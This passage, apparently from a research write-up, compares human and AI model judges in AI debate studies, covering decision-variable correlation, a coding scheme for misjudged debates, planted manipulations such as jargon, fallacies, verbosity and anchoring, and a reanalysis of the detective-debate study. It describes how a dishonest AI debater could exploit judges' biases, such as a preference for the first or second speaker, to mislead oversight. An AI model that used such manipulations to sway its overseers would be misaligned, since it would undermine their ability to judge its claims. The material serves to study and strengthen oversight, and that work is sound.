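When a model is much more accurate than people, κ and φ are low even if the model and the people find the same arguments convincing. Decision variable correlation tries to measure this similarity separately from accuracy. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that a judge converts the evidence into a score and chooses an answer based on whether the score is above or below a threshold. In a debate, the score would represent how strongly the judge leans towards answer A.

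*Decision-variable correlation* (Sebastian and Geisler, 2018) describes two judges with six quantities. Each judge has a threshold and a sensitivity, which is the distance between its scores when A is correct and its scores when B is correct. The other two quantities are the correlations between the judges' scores, one for cases where A is correct and one for cases where B is. A difference in accuracy changes the sensitivities, and a preference for one answer changes the thresholds, so neither has to change the correlations.

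Researchers cannot observe a person's scores directly, but they can estimate the correlation between two judges' scores from their verdicts. They assume that the scores follow a joint normal distribution, then find the correlation that best reproduces how often the verdicts coincide. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* did this for a person and a model of human vision.

In the next table, the model's accuracy rises while the human judge's stays at 80% and the decision variable correlation stays at 0.5. The table assumes that neither judge favours an answer.

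| Model's accuracy | φ | κ | Human error when the model is right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 19% |

The similarity between model and human judges is the same in every row by assumption, but a reader who saw only κ might think that the most accurate model weighed the arguments completely differently from people. The last column matters more to a researcher who needs a stand-in for human judges. It shows that the 99% accurate model is a poor guide to human failure, even with a decision variable correlation of 0.5.

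*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) adapted the method to compare image-recognition networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. After a correction for noise, the correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. More accurate networks were less similar to the monkeys. The cap on κ can't explain this trend, because decision variable correlation has no such cap.

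Qian and colleagues also show in a simulation that giving two observers the same preference for one category changes κ but not decision variable correlation, which they count as an advantage. In a debate study, however, this can hide a preference shared by people and the model, such as favouring the first speaker, that a dishonest debater might exploit. The researcher should therefore also report the thresholds and analyse the debates by speaking order as well as by answer.

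The method also doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, since a weak honest case pushes both judges' scores towards the wrong answer. Human noise lowers the estimate, as it lowers φ, so the estimate needs its own human ceiling. The estimate is also unreliable when one judge is almost always right. At the error rates in the last row of the table, 200 debates would contain about two model errors and one or two shared errors, too few to show whether the correlation is 0.5 or zero.

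## Finding out whether the same kinds of argument mislead both

The correlation between two judges' errors doesn't show which arguments caused them. The judges may get the same debate wrong for different reasons, or share a weakness but err on different debates. To find out what misleads each judge, a researcher can read the debates they got wrong and classify the causes, or plant a known flaw in one side's speeches and see which judges change their verdicts. Reading can reveal causes that nobody thought to test, but planting a flaw gives much better evidence of cause.

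### What researchers found in the mistaken debates

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong human verdicts in their main experiment, about 57 of them in debates. They read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and could assign more than one cause to an error. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater missed it or repeated an earlier quote. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence.

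Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters, found a similar pattern in about 24 debates that judges got wrong. The most common cause was again that the honest side failed to use important evidence. In 38% of these debates, the judge missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, so neither side could answer the other.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that a model judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Half came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules about an invented creature, and each debater defends a chain of reasoning, one of which contains reversed statements. In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other 12 debates were about questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest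 debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

| Cause | Khan: people, stories | Michael: people, stories | Kenton: model, logic | Kenton: model, misconceptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest debater's poor use of evidence or weak play | 67% | 46% | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Inattentive judge | 25% | 38% | 0 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's own faulty logic | 2% | no category | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Faulty or ambiguous question | no category | 13% | 0 | 6 of 12 |
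| Judge stopped after one round | not possible | 25% | not possible | not possible |

No column in the table shows people and a model judging the same task, so the table doesn't establish that people fail through inattention and models through bad logic. A logic puzzle leaves little room for a badly chosen quote, while a debate about a story seldom depends on a formal deduction. People might make just as many logical errors on PrOntoQA as the model did.

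The categories differ too. Kenton and colleagues gave each failure one cause, while the other two teams allowed several. Some causes depend on the rules. For example, only Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop. The debaters also varied in skill, which affects how often the honest side argues badly. Each team classified its own transcripts, so the teams may have used different thresholds for calling a quote "poor".

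Even within one study, a list of causes can be misleading if it covers only the mistakes. Poor quotes appeared in 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, but they may also be common in the debates the judges got right. The overall error rate was 12%. If 60% of the correctly judged debates also had poor quotes, the error rate would differ little, at 13% with poor quotes and 10% without them. If only 20% of the correctly judged debates had them, the rates would be 31% and 5%.

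The published categories also contain little about the dishonest side's methods. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of the debates that were judged wrongly, or about two, to rhetoric and style. Style may matter more often than that, because a coder who sees that a speech is full of jargon can't tell whether the judge would have chosen differently without it. The judge may not know either. Only 11% of Liu and colleagues' participants could name the style that the researchers had planted in their debate.

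### A common coding scheme

For a fair comparison, the same coders should apply the same categories to debates that both kinds of judge have read. The scheme below keeps the useful published categories and adds some for the dishonest side. Coders may assign several categories to one debate.

| Code | When the coder marks it | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question | The official answer is wrong, or both answers are defensible | Transcript and source |
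| Missing evidence | The honest side omits evidence that would have settled the question | Transcript and source |
| No reply | The honest side leaves a damaging claim unanswered | Transcript |
| Selective quotation | The dishonest side quotes accurately but leaves out context that changes the meaning | Transcript and source |
| Invalid inference | The dishonest side's conclusion does not follow from its evidence | Transcript |
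| Style | The dishonest side is much longer, more technical or more confident than its opponent | Transcript |
| Misreading | The judge gets the content of a speech wrong | Judge's explanation |
| Refuted claim | The judge relies on a claim that the honest side has refuted | Judge's explanation |
| Faulty reasoning | The judge draws an invalid conclusion that neither side proposed | Judge's explanation |

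The coders should not know whether they are assessing a human or a model error. The researcher can arrange this as follows:

1. Sample equal numbers of debates from the four outcomes: both right, only the human wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong.
2. Ask two coders to mark the transcript codes independently, with the correct answer but without either verdict.
3. Show them the judges' explanations in a common format, such as the one statement that most influenced the verdict and a sentence on why.
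4. Ask the coders to guess whether each explanation came from a person or a model. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, they were not really blind.
5. Report the coders' agreement on each code, using ordinary kappa.

The analysis then weights the four groups back to their real proportions and compares each judge's error rate on debates with and without a given code. If the model's error rate is much higher on debates with invalid inferences, and people's is only slightly higher, that suggests such inferences mislead the model more than they mislead people.

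If judges err more often in debates that contain a certain kind of argument, that only suggests the argument misled them, because debaters don't choose their methods at random. A dishonest debater may turn to jargon when the evidence for its answer is thin. Jargon would then appear mainly in debates that are easy to judge, and could seem harmless or even helpful to accuracy. Judges' explanations of their verdicts are also imperfect evidence, since people and models can both give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with their verdict.

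### Planting the same flaw for both judges

An experiment avoids this problem because researchers choose at random which speeches contain the flaw. They test every combination of three factors: the type of manipulation, the side that receives it, and whether a person or a model judges. If jargon sways people more than models but length sways models more than people, the type of manipulation and the type of judge interact.

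The manipulation has to give one side an advantage. Khan and colleagues varied length differently for the two kinds of judge. For a model judge, they ran a tournament among debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments tended to win. For human judges, they compared debates in which all the arguments were short with debates in which all were long. Length could not favour either side in those debates, so the two experiments don't show whether people share the model's preference.

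Liu and colleagues' detective debates come close to the design needed. For each of four stories, they wrote one ordinary debate and two manipulated versions for every combination of four styles and two sides. That makes 17 debates per story and 68 in all. In each manipulated version, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the opening statements and the opponent's speeches unchanged.

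A study that compares people with models could improve on three features of this design:

- **Changes in content.** To make a speech longer, Liu and colleagues gave it an additional supporting reason. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one is not necessarily biased towards length. Restating the existing reasons in more words would be a cleaner test.
- **The opponent's reply.** The unchanged opponent answers the original speech, so it can't point out a fallacy that the researchers added later. This isolates the effect of the fallacy but removes the protection that debate is supposed to provide. A second set of versions should let the opponent respond to the manipulated speech. Kenton and colleagues' model judge often failed even when the honest debater had identified the flaw, and people might make better use of such a reply.
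- **Selection by models.** Liu and colleagues' filter, which kept only manipulated debates that had moved a model, favours manipulations that work on models. Independent raters should instead check that each version contains the intended flaw and the same evidence as the original.

The manipulations should include some that exploit weaknesses already suspected in either judge. For example, Khan and colleagues' software marked quotes as unverified if they did not appear in the story. Their model judges sometimes believed these quotes despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Planting a few unverified quotes would show whether human judges also believe them.

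Each person should read only one version of each story, while a model can read them all.

### The regression

The analysis predicts which side a judge chooses. Let M be 1 for a model judge and 0 for a person. Let C be +1 if side A defends the correct answer and −1 if side B does. For each type of manipulation k, let Xₖ be +1 if side A uses it, −1 if side B uses it, and 0 if neither does. Then:

log-odds of choosing A = α + γM + δC + ηCM + Σ(βₖXₖ + θₖXₖM)

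The Σ sums the last part over all types of manipulation. Liu and colleagues used a simpler version for people alone, with only α and the β coefficients.

| Coefficient | What it measures |
|---|---|
| α | How far people lean towards side A, whichever answer it defends |
| γ | How much further the model leans towards side A |
| δ | How strongly people are drawn to the correct answer |
| η | How much more strongly the model is drawn to it |
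| βₖ | How far manipulation k moves people towards the side that uses it |
| θₖ | How much further manipulation k moves the model |

The model's susceptibility to manipulation k is βₖ + θₖ. If every θ is zero, each manipulation moves model and human judges equally. If the θs are all equal but not zero, the model is more or less susceptible than human judges by the same amount for every type of manipulation. The interaction test checks whether the θs differ by comparing the full regression with one that forces them to be equal. With four types, the test has three degrees of freedom.

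Noise complicates this test because if some people choose almost at random, all the human β coefficients shrink towards zero. Suppose the human coefficients are 0.2 for jargon and 0.4 for length, and the model's are 0.4 and 0.8. The θs are then 0.2 and 0.4, which are unequal, although both judges are twice as susceptible to length as to jargon. The researcher should therefore also check whether multiplying all the human coefficients by a single number reproduces the model's. Noise alone can't reverse the order, so it is stronger evidence of different weaknesses if jargon works better than length on people but worse than length on the model.

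Whether a coefficient (β) of zero is a good result depends on the kind of argument. Empty jargon adds nothing to a case, so a good judge should ignore it and have a β of zero. A fallacy makes a case worse, so β should be negative, because a good judge should move away from the side that uses it. A judge with a β of zero for fallacies found the flawed argument just as convincing as the sound one.

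The regression also assumes that a manipulation helps the right and wrong sides equally. Researchers can check this by estimating its effect separately for each side. They should also allow for differences between stories, either by adding terms that let the baseline and the effect of each manipulation vary by story, or by resampling whole stories.

### An invented example

In this invented example, people and a model both split evenly between the two sides when neither uses a manipulation. When one side uses jargon, 70% of people choose that side, a shift of 20 percentage points, but only 55% of the model's verdicts favour it. When one side makes a longer argument, 55% of people and 70% of the model's verdicts favour that side.

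| Manipulation | Shift in human verdicts | Shift in model verdicts | β | θ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jargon | 20 points | 5 points | 0.85 | −0.65 |
| Length | 5 points | 20 points | 0.20 | +0.65 |
| Both types pooled | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | 0.51 | 0 |

A study that pooled the two types of argument would find no difference between people and the model. A researcher who then used the model to test a defence against jargon would greatly underestimate how much jargon misleads people.

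Error correlation (φ) would hardly reveal the difference either. Suppose the wrong side always uses one of the manipulations, each appears in half the debates, and the judges' errors are independent within each type. Each judge is then wrong on 62.5% of the debates, and φ is about −0.02. If the model had exactly the same weaknesses as people, φ would be about +0.02. Telling these values apart would take more than 3,000 debates. The interaction, however, would be more than four standard errors from zero with only 400 verdicts from each kind of judge, 200 on each manipulation.

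Real effects are likely to be smaller and harder to measure. When judges split about evenly, the standard error of the shift for one type is roughly 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of people who read debates of that type. Liu and colleagues planned for 80 people per type, which gives a standard error of 5.6 points, and their 95% intervals were about 22 points wide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between people's shift and a model's, a study would need about 200 people per type, even with a perfect measurement of the model's shift.

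### Experiments on people and models

Researchers have tested both kinds of judge with planted flaws, though mostly outside debate. An early example is *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Label Over Logic?* by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) reports that this earlier study found misinformation and authority cues could sway both human and model evaluators. Even when a cue sways both judges, it may affect one much more than the other.

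Nahar and colleagues had 505 people and three models rate how logical the same comments about news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained one of eight logical fallacies. Some saw no information about the author, while others read that the comments came from a person, an AI or a combination of the two. The next table shows how much lower the fallacious comments scored than the sound ones, so a larger number means the judge was better at telling them apart.

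| Judge | No label | Labelled as written by a human |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1.47 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

People distinguished fallacious comments from the others better than all three models when the comments had no label, but worse than all three when a label said that a person had written them. The label raised people's average rating of fallacious comments from 2.40 to 3.35, while no model's average rose by more than 0.11. Testing a model judge would therefore reveal almost nothing about this human weakness.

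Ratings also varied with the kind of fallacy. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, and to false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more. The models gave low ratings to false dilemmas but higher ratings to appeals to nature and tradition. Both people and models gave low ratings to slippery-slope arguments.

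These results by type are less certain than the effect of the label. The experiment used only about six comments for each fallacy, so a few unusually convincing ones could have changed the order. Nahar and colleagues also compared the types separately for people and for models, which is weaker evidence that people and models differ than a direct test of the interaction. The sound and fallacious comments were separate texts, so they may have differed in more than their logic. Nobody argued against the comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent's reply would have exposed the fallacies.

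Studies of legal judgment also suggest that the difference between people and models depends on the type of bias. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for a halo effect, in which prestige makes someone seem more credible, and for a tendency to see victims as more virtuous. The models had a weaker halo effect than the human benchmarks but a stronger bias towards victims. The results varied considerably between models and between runs.

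The clearest example of a model and human judges responding to opposite factors is in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025). Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial, with four versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

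The human effect may have been modest. With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges would have read each version, and the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the defendant's attributes as influencing the judges "at the margins". The case also had no known correct answer, so the experiment measured what influenced the decisions but couldn't identify errors, and following precedent is usually a legitimate reason for a ruling.

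Students who had taken part in the same experiment responded much as GPT-4o did. If Posner and Saran had compared the model only with students, they would have found a close match and missed how it differed from professional judges. The human judges in a debate study should therefore resemble the people who would supervise the AI systems, because a model may share one group's weaknesses but not another's.

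## A worked comparison: detective debates judged by 369 people and six models

In the detective study by Liu and colleagues, people and models judged the same 68 debates, with the same manipulations planted in them. The published analysis covers only the human verdicts. The team had preregistered a hypothesis that human and model judges would differ, but dropped it from the paper. They say they dropped it because they considered the size of the manipulations' effects more important, and because the debates they had selected using models also shifted human verdicts in the same direction. But two kinds of judge can shift in the same direction and still fail on different debates. The model verdicts appear in an appendix, so we can still carry out much of the comparison.

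### How the study worked

The four mysteries come from a puzzle website where readers vote on each suspect's guilt. In every debate, one side accuses the culprit and the other accuses the innocent suspect who looked guiltiest in those votes. In one mystery, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The correct side accuses Fiona, whose pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. The other side accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit had large pockets.

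A language model wrote the speeches. Each side retells the story, argues for its accusation and rebuts the other side's. In the anchoring versions, one side keeps returning to a fact from its opening. The jargon versions describe ordinary facts in technical terms, so a witness's small mistake about time might become a "localized temporal inconsistency". The fallacy versions use one of seven fallacies, such as a straw man or a false dilemma, and the verbose versions add a second supporting reason.

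Each person judged one debate. After exclusions, each of the four unmanipulated debates had about 18 human judges, and each of the 64 manipulated ones had four or five. Each of the six models judged all 68 debates once, for a total of 408 model verdicts.

### What moved people

People chose the side that spoke first in 67% of verdicts when that side used a manipulation, and in 50% when its opponent did. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using the manipulation (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four manipulations therefore had a clear effect when pooled, but none had a statistically significant effect on its own, and a test found no evidence that their effects differed (p = 0.96).

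When neither speaker used a manipulation, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used one. The shift in people's choices therefore appears only when the second speaker used one. This pattern may be chance, since the 71% comes from 72 people and four debates, or manipulations may do little for a side that already has an advantage.

People were poor at noticing the manipulations. They reported biased debating in 55% of the manipulated debates and in 49% of the others. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other participants (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and experience with debates or detective stories didn't reliably help.

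Participants could also explain their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave an explanation. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16, many of whom had focused on the colonel's pockets. But in the story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The higher overall accuracy may therefore be due as much to differences between the stories as to a better way of judging.

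### People and models did well on different stories

The model figures from here on are our own calculations from the verdicts that Liu and colleagues published. Overall, people were right in 190 of 369 verdicts (51%) and the models in 216 of 408 (53%), both close to guessing. People and models differ greatly when the stories are split by speaking order.

| Which side spoke first | People correct | Models correct |
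|---|---:|---:|
| The side accusing the culprit (two stories) | 112 of 179 (63%) | 87 of 204 (43%) |
| The side accusing the innocent suspect (two stories) | 78 of 190 (41%) | 129 of 204 (63%) |

People did better by about 20 points on the stories where the correct side spoke first, and the models did better by about 22 points on the other two. A researcher who used the models to find the debates that people misjudge would have looked mainly at the wrong stories.

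The unmanipulated debates made up a fifth of the human verdicts but only a seventeenth of the model verdicts. The reversal remains if we count only manipulated debates, so this imbalance doesn't explain it. In those debates, people were right 60% and 43% of the time, and the models 43% and 63%.

Nor do all six models follow the average:

| Judge | Correct when the culprit's side spoke first | Correct when it spoke second | Shift towards the manipulated side |
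|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 63% | 41% | 9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 71% | 27 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 74% | 20 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 44% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56% | 44% | 6 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15% | 68% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 79% | 36 points |

Like people, the two Gemini models were more accurate when the culprit's side spoke first. Gemini 2.5 Flash came within three points of human accuracy in both rows of the earlier table, but it had the largest shift towards manipulated arguments. Researchers who tested only this model would have concluded that models and people respond to speaking order in the same way, while those who tested only GPT-4.1 Mini would have concluded the opposite.

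Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an average shift close to the human one, but it chose the correct side in all 17 debates about the quarterback and the wrong side in all 17 about a missing briefcase. No manipulation changed its verdict in either story. Its similar average shift is therefore weak evidence that it judges arguments as people do.

### Speaking order or the stories themselves?

One explanation for the reversal is that people favour the first speaker, while most of these models favour the second. Another is that the two stories in which the culprit's side spoke first are easier for people and harder for models. Each story appeared in only one order, so the study can't separate these explanations.

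The next table adds the votes of website readers, who had the full mystery without a debate. It shows the share of votes on the actual culprit that were "guilty". Liu and colleagues report human accuracy by story only for the 242 people whose explanations they analysed.

| Story | Culprit's side spoke | Website readers | People judging debates | Models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quarterback | First | 82% | 72% | 51% |
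| Necklace | First | 58% | 66% | 34% |
| Briefcase | Second | 66% | 29% | 56% |
| Trophy | Second | 88% | 51% | 71% |

Readers identified the culprit far more easily in the trophy story than in the necklace story, but people who judged the debates did better on the necklace story. A preference for the first speaker would explain this. The models' results follow the readers' votes more closely, so differences between the stories might be enough to explain how the models did. The comparison with readers is only suggestive, because the debates leave out much of each mystery and may make an easy case hard.

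People and the models also agree on which stories are easier when the speaking order is the same. The quarterback was easier than the necklace, and the trophy easier than the briefcase, for both groups and for the readers. The same stories may therefore be difficult for people and models, but speaking order affects the two groups in opposite ways, which hides the similarity. There are only two such comparisons, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

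Liu and colleagues report that the difference between the two speaking orders was highly significant for human judges (p < 0.001), but their test treats all 369 people as independent and doesn't account for there being only four stories. Even if speaking order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two stories with the culprit's side first were the two people found easiest, since there are six ways to choose two stories from four. That chance is too high for the reversal to establish that speaking order matters for stories in general.

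Evidence from other tasks makes it plausible that some models prefer whichever option comes second. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of text summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference changed with the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in only one. Haiku also chose the second speaker in 50 of the 68 detective debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that a model judge favoured the second speaker in debates where that speaker could answer the first.

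The labels could matter too. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the label "B" over "A", separately from its preference for the side that spoke last. Newer models may not share this bias, but the first speaker in the detective debates is always "Side A", so a preference for the second speaker would look the same as a preference for the letter B.

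### The models' larger shift

The models moved towards the manipulated side by about 25 points, three times as far as people. They moved by similar amounts for all four manipulations:

| Manipulation | Shift in people (95% interval) | Shift in models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points (−2.4 to 20.4) | 27 points |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24 points |
| Jargon | 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8) | 24 points |
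| Verbosity | 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3) | 26 points |

The model figures are inflated because Liu and colleagues used these same verdicts to select the debates. Their filter ensures that, for each of the 64 manipulated debates, at least one of the six models gave a different verdict than it did on the unmanipulated version, always in the expected direction. The filter alone guarantees a shift of at least 16.7 points, even if the manipulations had no real effect and the verdicts changed for unrelated reasons.

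In total, 97 of the 384 model verdicts on manipulated debates changed, which is the 25-point shift. We should compare that shift with the minimum of 16.7 points rather than with zero, and we can't tell how far the models would have moved without the selection. The claim that models are three times as susceptible as people therefore has little support.

The selection may also have increased the human shift, if arguments that move models tend to move people too. But Liu and colleagues didn't select debates by human verdicts, so the selection didn't guarantee that people would shift in the expected direction.

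Anchoring and verbosity have the largest effects on both people and models, but the differences between effects are too small to show whether the two groups share a pattern of weaknesses. The largest and smallest model shifts differ by only three verdicts out of 96. Each human estimate has a standard error of nearly 6 points, larger than the 4-point difference between the highest and lowest estimates.

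The selection rule is a poor explanation for the reversal between stories. Each story has as many debates with a manipulated first speaker as with a manipulated second speaker, so the forced changes largely cancel out in a story's accuracy. The four unmanipulated debates also show the reversal. People were right 75% of the time when the culprit's side spoke first and about 32% when it spoke second. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second.

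### What the released data could add

We can't calculate an error correlation (φ) across debates from the published tables, because they give human results by condition and not for each of the 68 debates. Liu and colleagues say they have released the debates, their analysis code and de-identified participant responses. If those responses record which debate each person read, anyone can match them with the published model verdicts and calculate φ.

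The team's earlier work suggests they want to support this kind of analysis. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues recommended storing each verdict and its explanation with the full transcript and the speaking positions. Their project page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, set September 2026 as the target for a full dataset and a model of how people judge debates.

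Even with the right data, φ would probably be close to zero and hard to interpret. If errors were otherwise independent, the reversal between the two pairs of stories would produce a φ of only about −0.04. The effect is this small, despite a 20-point difference in accuracy, because most of the variation in single verdicts lies within each pair of stories. The manipulations would raise φ, because both people and models made more errors when the wrong side used one. In the manipulated debates, this would add about 0.09, partly because of the selection rule.

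If all 369 human verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for a φ of zero would run from about −0.10 to 0.10, but with only four stories the true uncertainty is larger. The human ceiling may also be low, since differences in accuracy between the stories would by themselves produce a φ of only about 0.1 between two people. Several people read each debate, so the released responses could give a better estimate of that ceiling.

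The explanations might reveal more than φ. Researchers could code the models' short reasons the same way as the human explanations and see whether models that accused the colonel also relied on his pockets. The models may have made up those reasons after reaching a verdict, but people also explained their verdicts only after giving them.

### A design that would settle the reversal

Both kinds of judge would need to see every story in both orders. Unlike most sequential speeches, those in the detective debates may be swappable, because the model that wrote them responded to a fixed summary of the opponent's case and never saw the opponent's wording. Researchers could therefore swap the existing speeches and check for phrases that no longer make sense.

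Zhang and colleagues show how two orders separate the effects. Adapted to debates with known answers, their equations are:

log-odds of a correct verdict, correct side first = strength of the correct case + first-speaker advantage

log-odds of a correct verdict, correct side second = strength of the correct case − first-speaker advantage

When the same debates are judged in both orders, the average of the two log-odds gives the strength of the case, and half their difference gives the first-speaker advantage. The study used different stories in each order, so the strength of the case may also have changed, and the equations can't be solved. If the percentages had come from the same debates, people's 63% and 41% would mean a first-speaker advantage of 0.45, and the models' 43% and 63% would mean one of −0.41. The strength of the correct case would be about 0.1 for both, so people and models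 would differ mainly in which speaker they favour.

A follow-up study should start with unmanipulated debates and include many more stories. With 40 stories, five people could read each story in each order, with each person judging only one debate. That would take 400 people, as in the original study. The standard error of the human order effect would be about 5 percentage points, or 6 if the effect varied considerably between stories. An effect as large as the original 21.5-point difference would be easy to detect.

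The researchers should give each model several differently worded debates per story, because one verdict per speaking order on 40 stories would leave a standard error of roughly 11 points. They should also swap the labels "A" and "B" independently of speaking order and report each model's results separately.

Swapping the order of the speeches about the quarterback and the necklace would help distinguish the two explanations. If speaking order caused the reversal, people should become less accurate on those stories and most of the models more accurate. If the stories caused it, people should be more accurate than the models in either order.

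## What other studies with both kinds of judge have found

At least three other studies compared human and model judges on debates. Khan and colleagues used debates about stories hidden from the judges, and Carro and colleagues used debates about unfamiliar science. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19. A fourth study, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), compared human and model ratings of single speeches. All four report mainly accuracies or ratings, so most of the evidence on shared errors requires further calculation.

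| Material | People correct after debate | Models correct after debate | Did both judge the same text? | Can anyone calculate error overlap? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Hidden stories | 88% | 76% | Yes | Yes, from the individual verdicts |
| COVID-19 claims | 70% | 70%, or 79% with personas | Same claims, but separate debates | Roughly, from published agreement rates |
| Unfamiliar science | 58% | 79% to 96% (commercial models) | Same set of 200 debates | Yes, from the individual verdicts |
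| Single speeches | | | Yes | No, because there are no right answers |

### Hidden stories: people ahead of models

In 2024, people judged better than models under every protocol that Khan and colleagues tried.

| Help given to the judge | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both kinds of judge by 28 points, and both did best with debate and worst without help. This supports the ranking claim only weakly, because three protocols can be ordered in just six ways. Allowing questions, a smaller design choice, made no difference to people's accuracy, but model judges became less accurate when a model questioned the debaters. Researchers who tested only models would therefore have advised against allowing questions.

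We can learn little about shared errors from these accuracies. The model was wrong 24% of the time and people 12%, so the model's errors could have included all of the human errors or none of them. The human error rate on the debates that the model judged correctly could therefore have been anything from 0 to 16%.

The study's data could narrow this range. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts that people had read, and Khan and colleagues used its verdicts to check whether its confidence matched its accuracy. They also collected 953 human verdicts on 47 test questions, about 20 per question across all the protocols. With the individual verdicts, a researcher could calculate the error correlation (φ) and the human ceiling. The interval would be wide because there are only 47 questions and people made few errors in debates.

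Human judges no longer clearly outperform models. GPT-4o did as well as people on the COVID-19 claims, six newer models did about as well as people on the detective debates, and all five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested without planted beliefs did much better than people. But the tasks also changed, and the models may already have known the answers to the questions about COVID-19 and science, so the later results don't show how much better models have become at weighing arguments.

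### Unfamiliar science: debate helped people but not most models

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computing and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government banned them, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides and showed every debate in two speaking orders, which gave 200 versions.

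The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The next table covers the 92 people in the main debate condition and six of the models, none of which had a planted belief.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
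| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Much of the contrast between people and Claude Sonnet 4 comes from their different starting points. Of the 54 people who began with the false statement, 19 (35%) switched to the true one. Of the 38 who began with the true statement, 4 (11%) abandoned it. Claude abandoned the true statement about as often, in 17 of 162 cases (10%), and switched from the false statement to the true one in 5 of 28 cases (18%).

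A judge who starts out right 85% of the time has far more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. If people had started at 85% and changed their minds at the rates above, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. This is only an illustration, since people who knew the answers would presumably be less likely to abandon them than people who were guessing. People did correct a larger share of their errors than Claude did, but the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points.

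The results also bear on the ranking claim. People's accuracy rose by 16 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy, a difference of about 19 points with a standard error of 9. Claude's accuracy fell to 79% with debate and to 77% with consultancy, so a researcher who tested only Claude would have found no clear reason to prefer debate.

After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they were no more accurate than before. Claude's average confidence fell from 85 to 81. An experiment that used Claude in place of people would not have shown the false confidence that a single persuasive adviser gave them.

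### Planted beliefs

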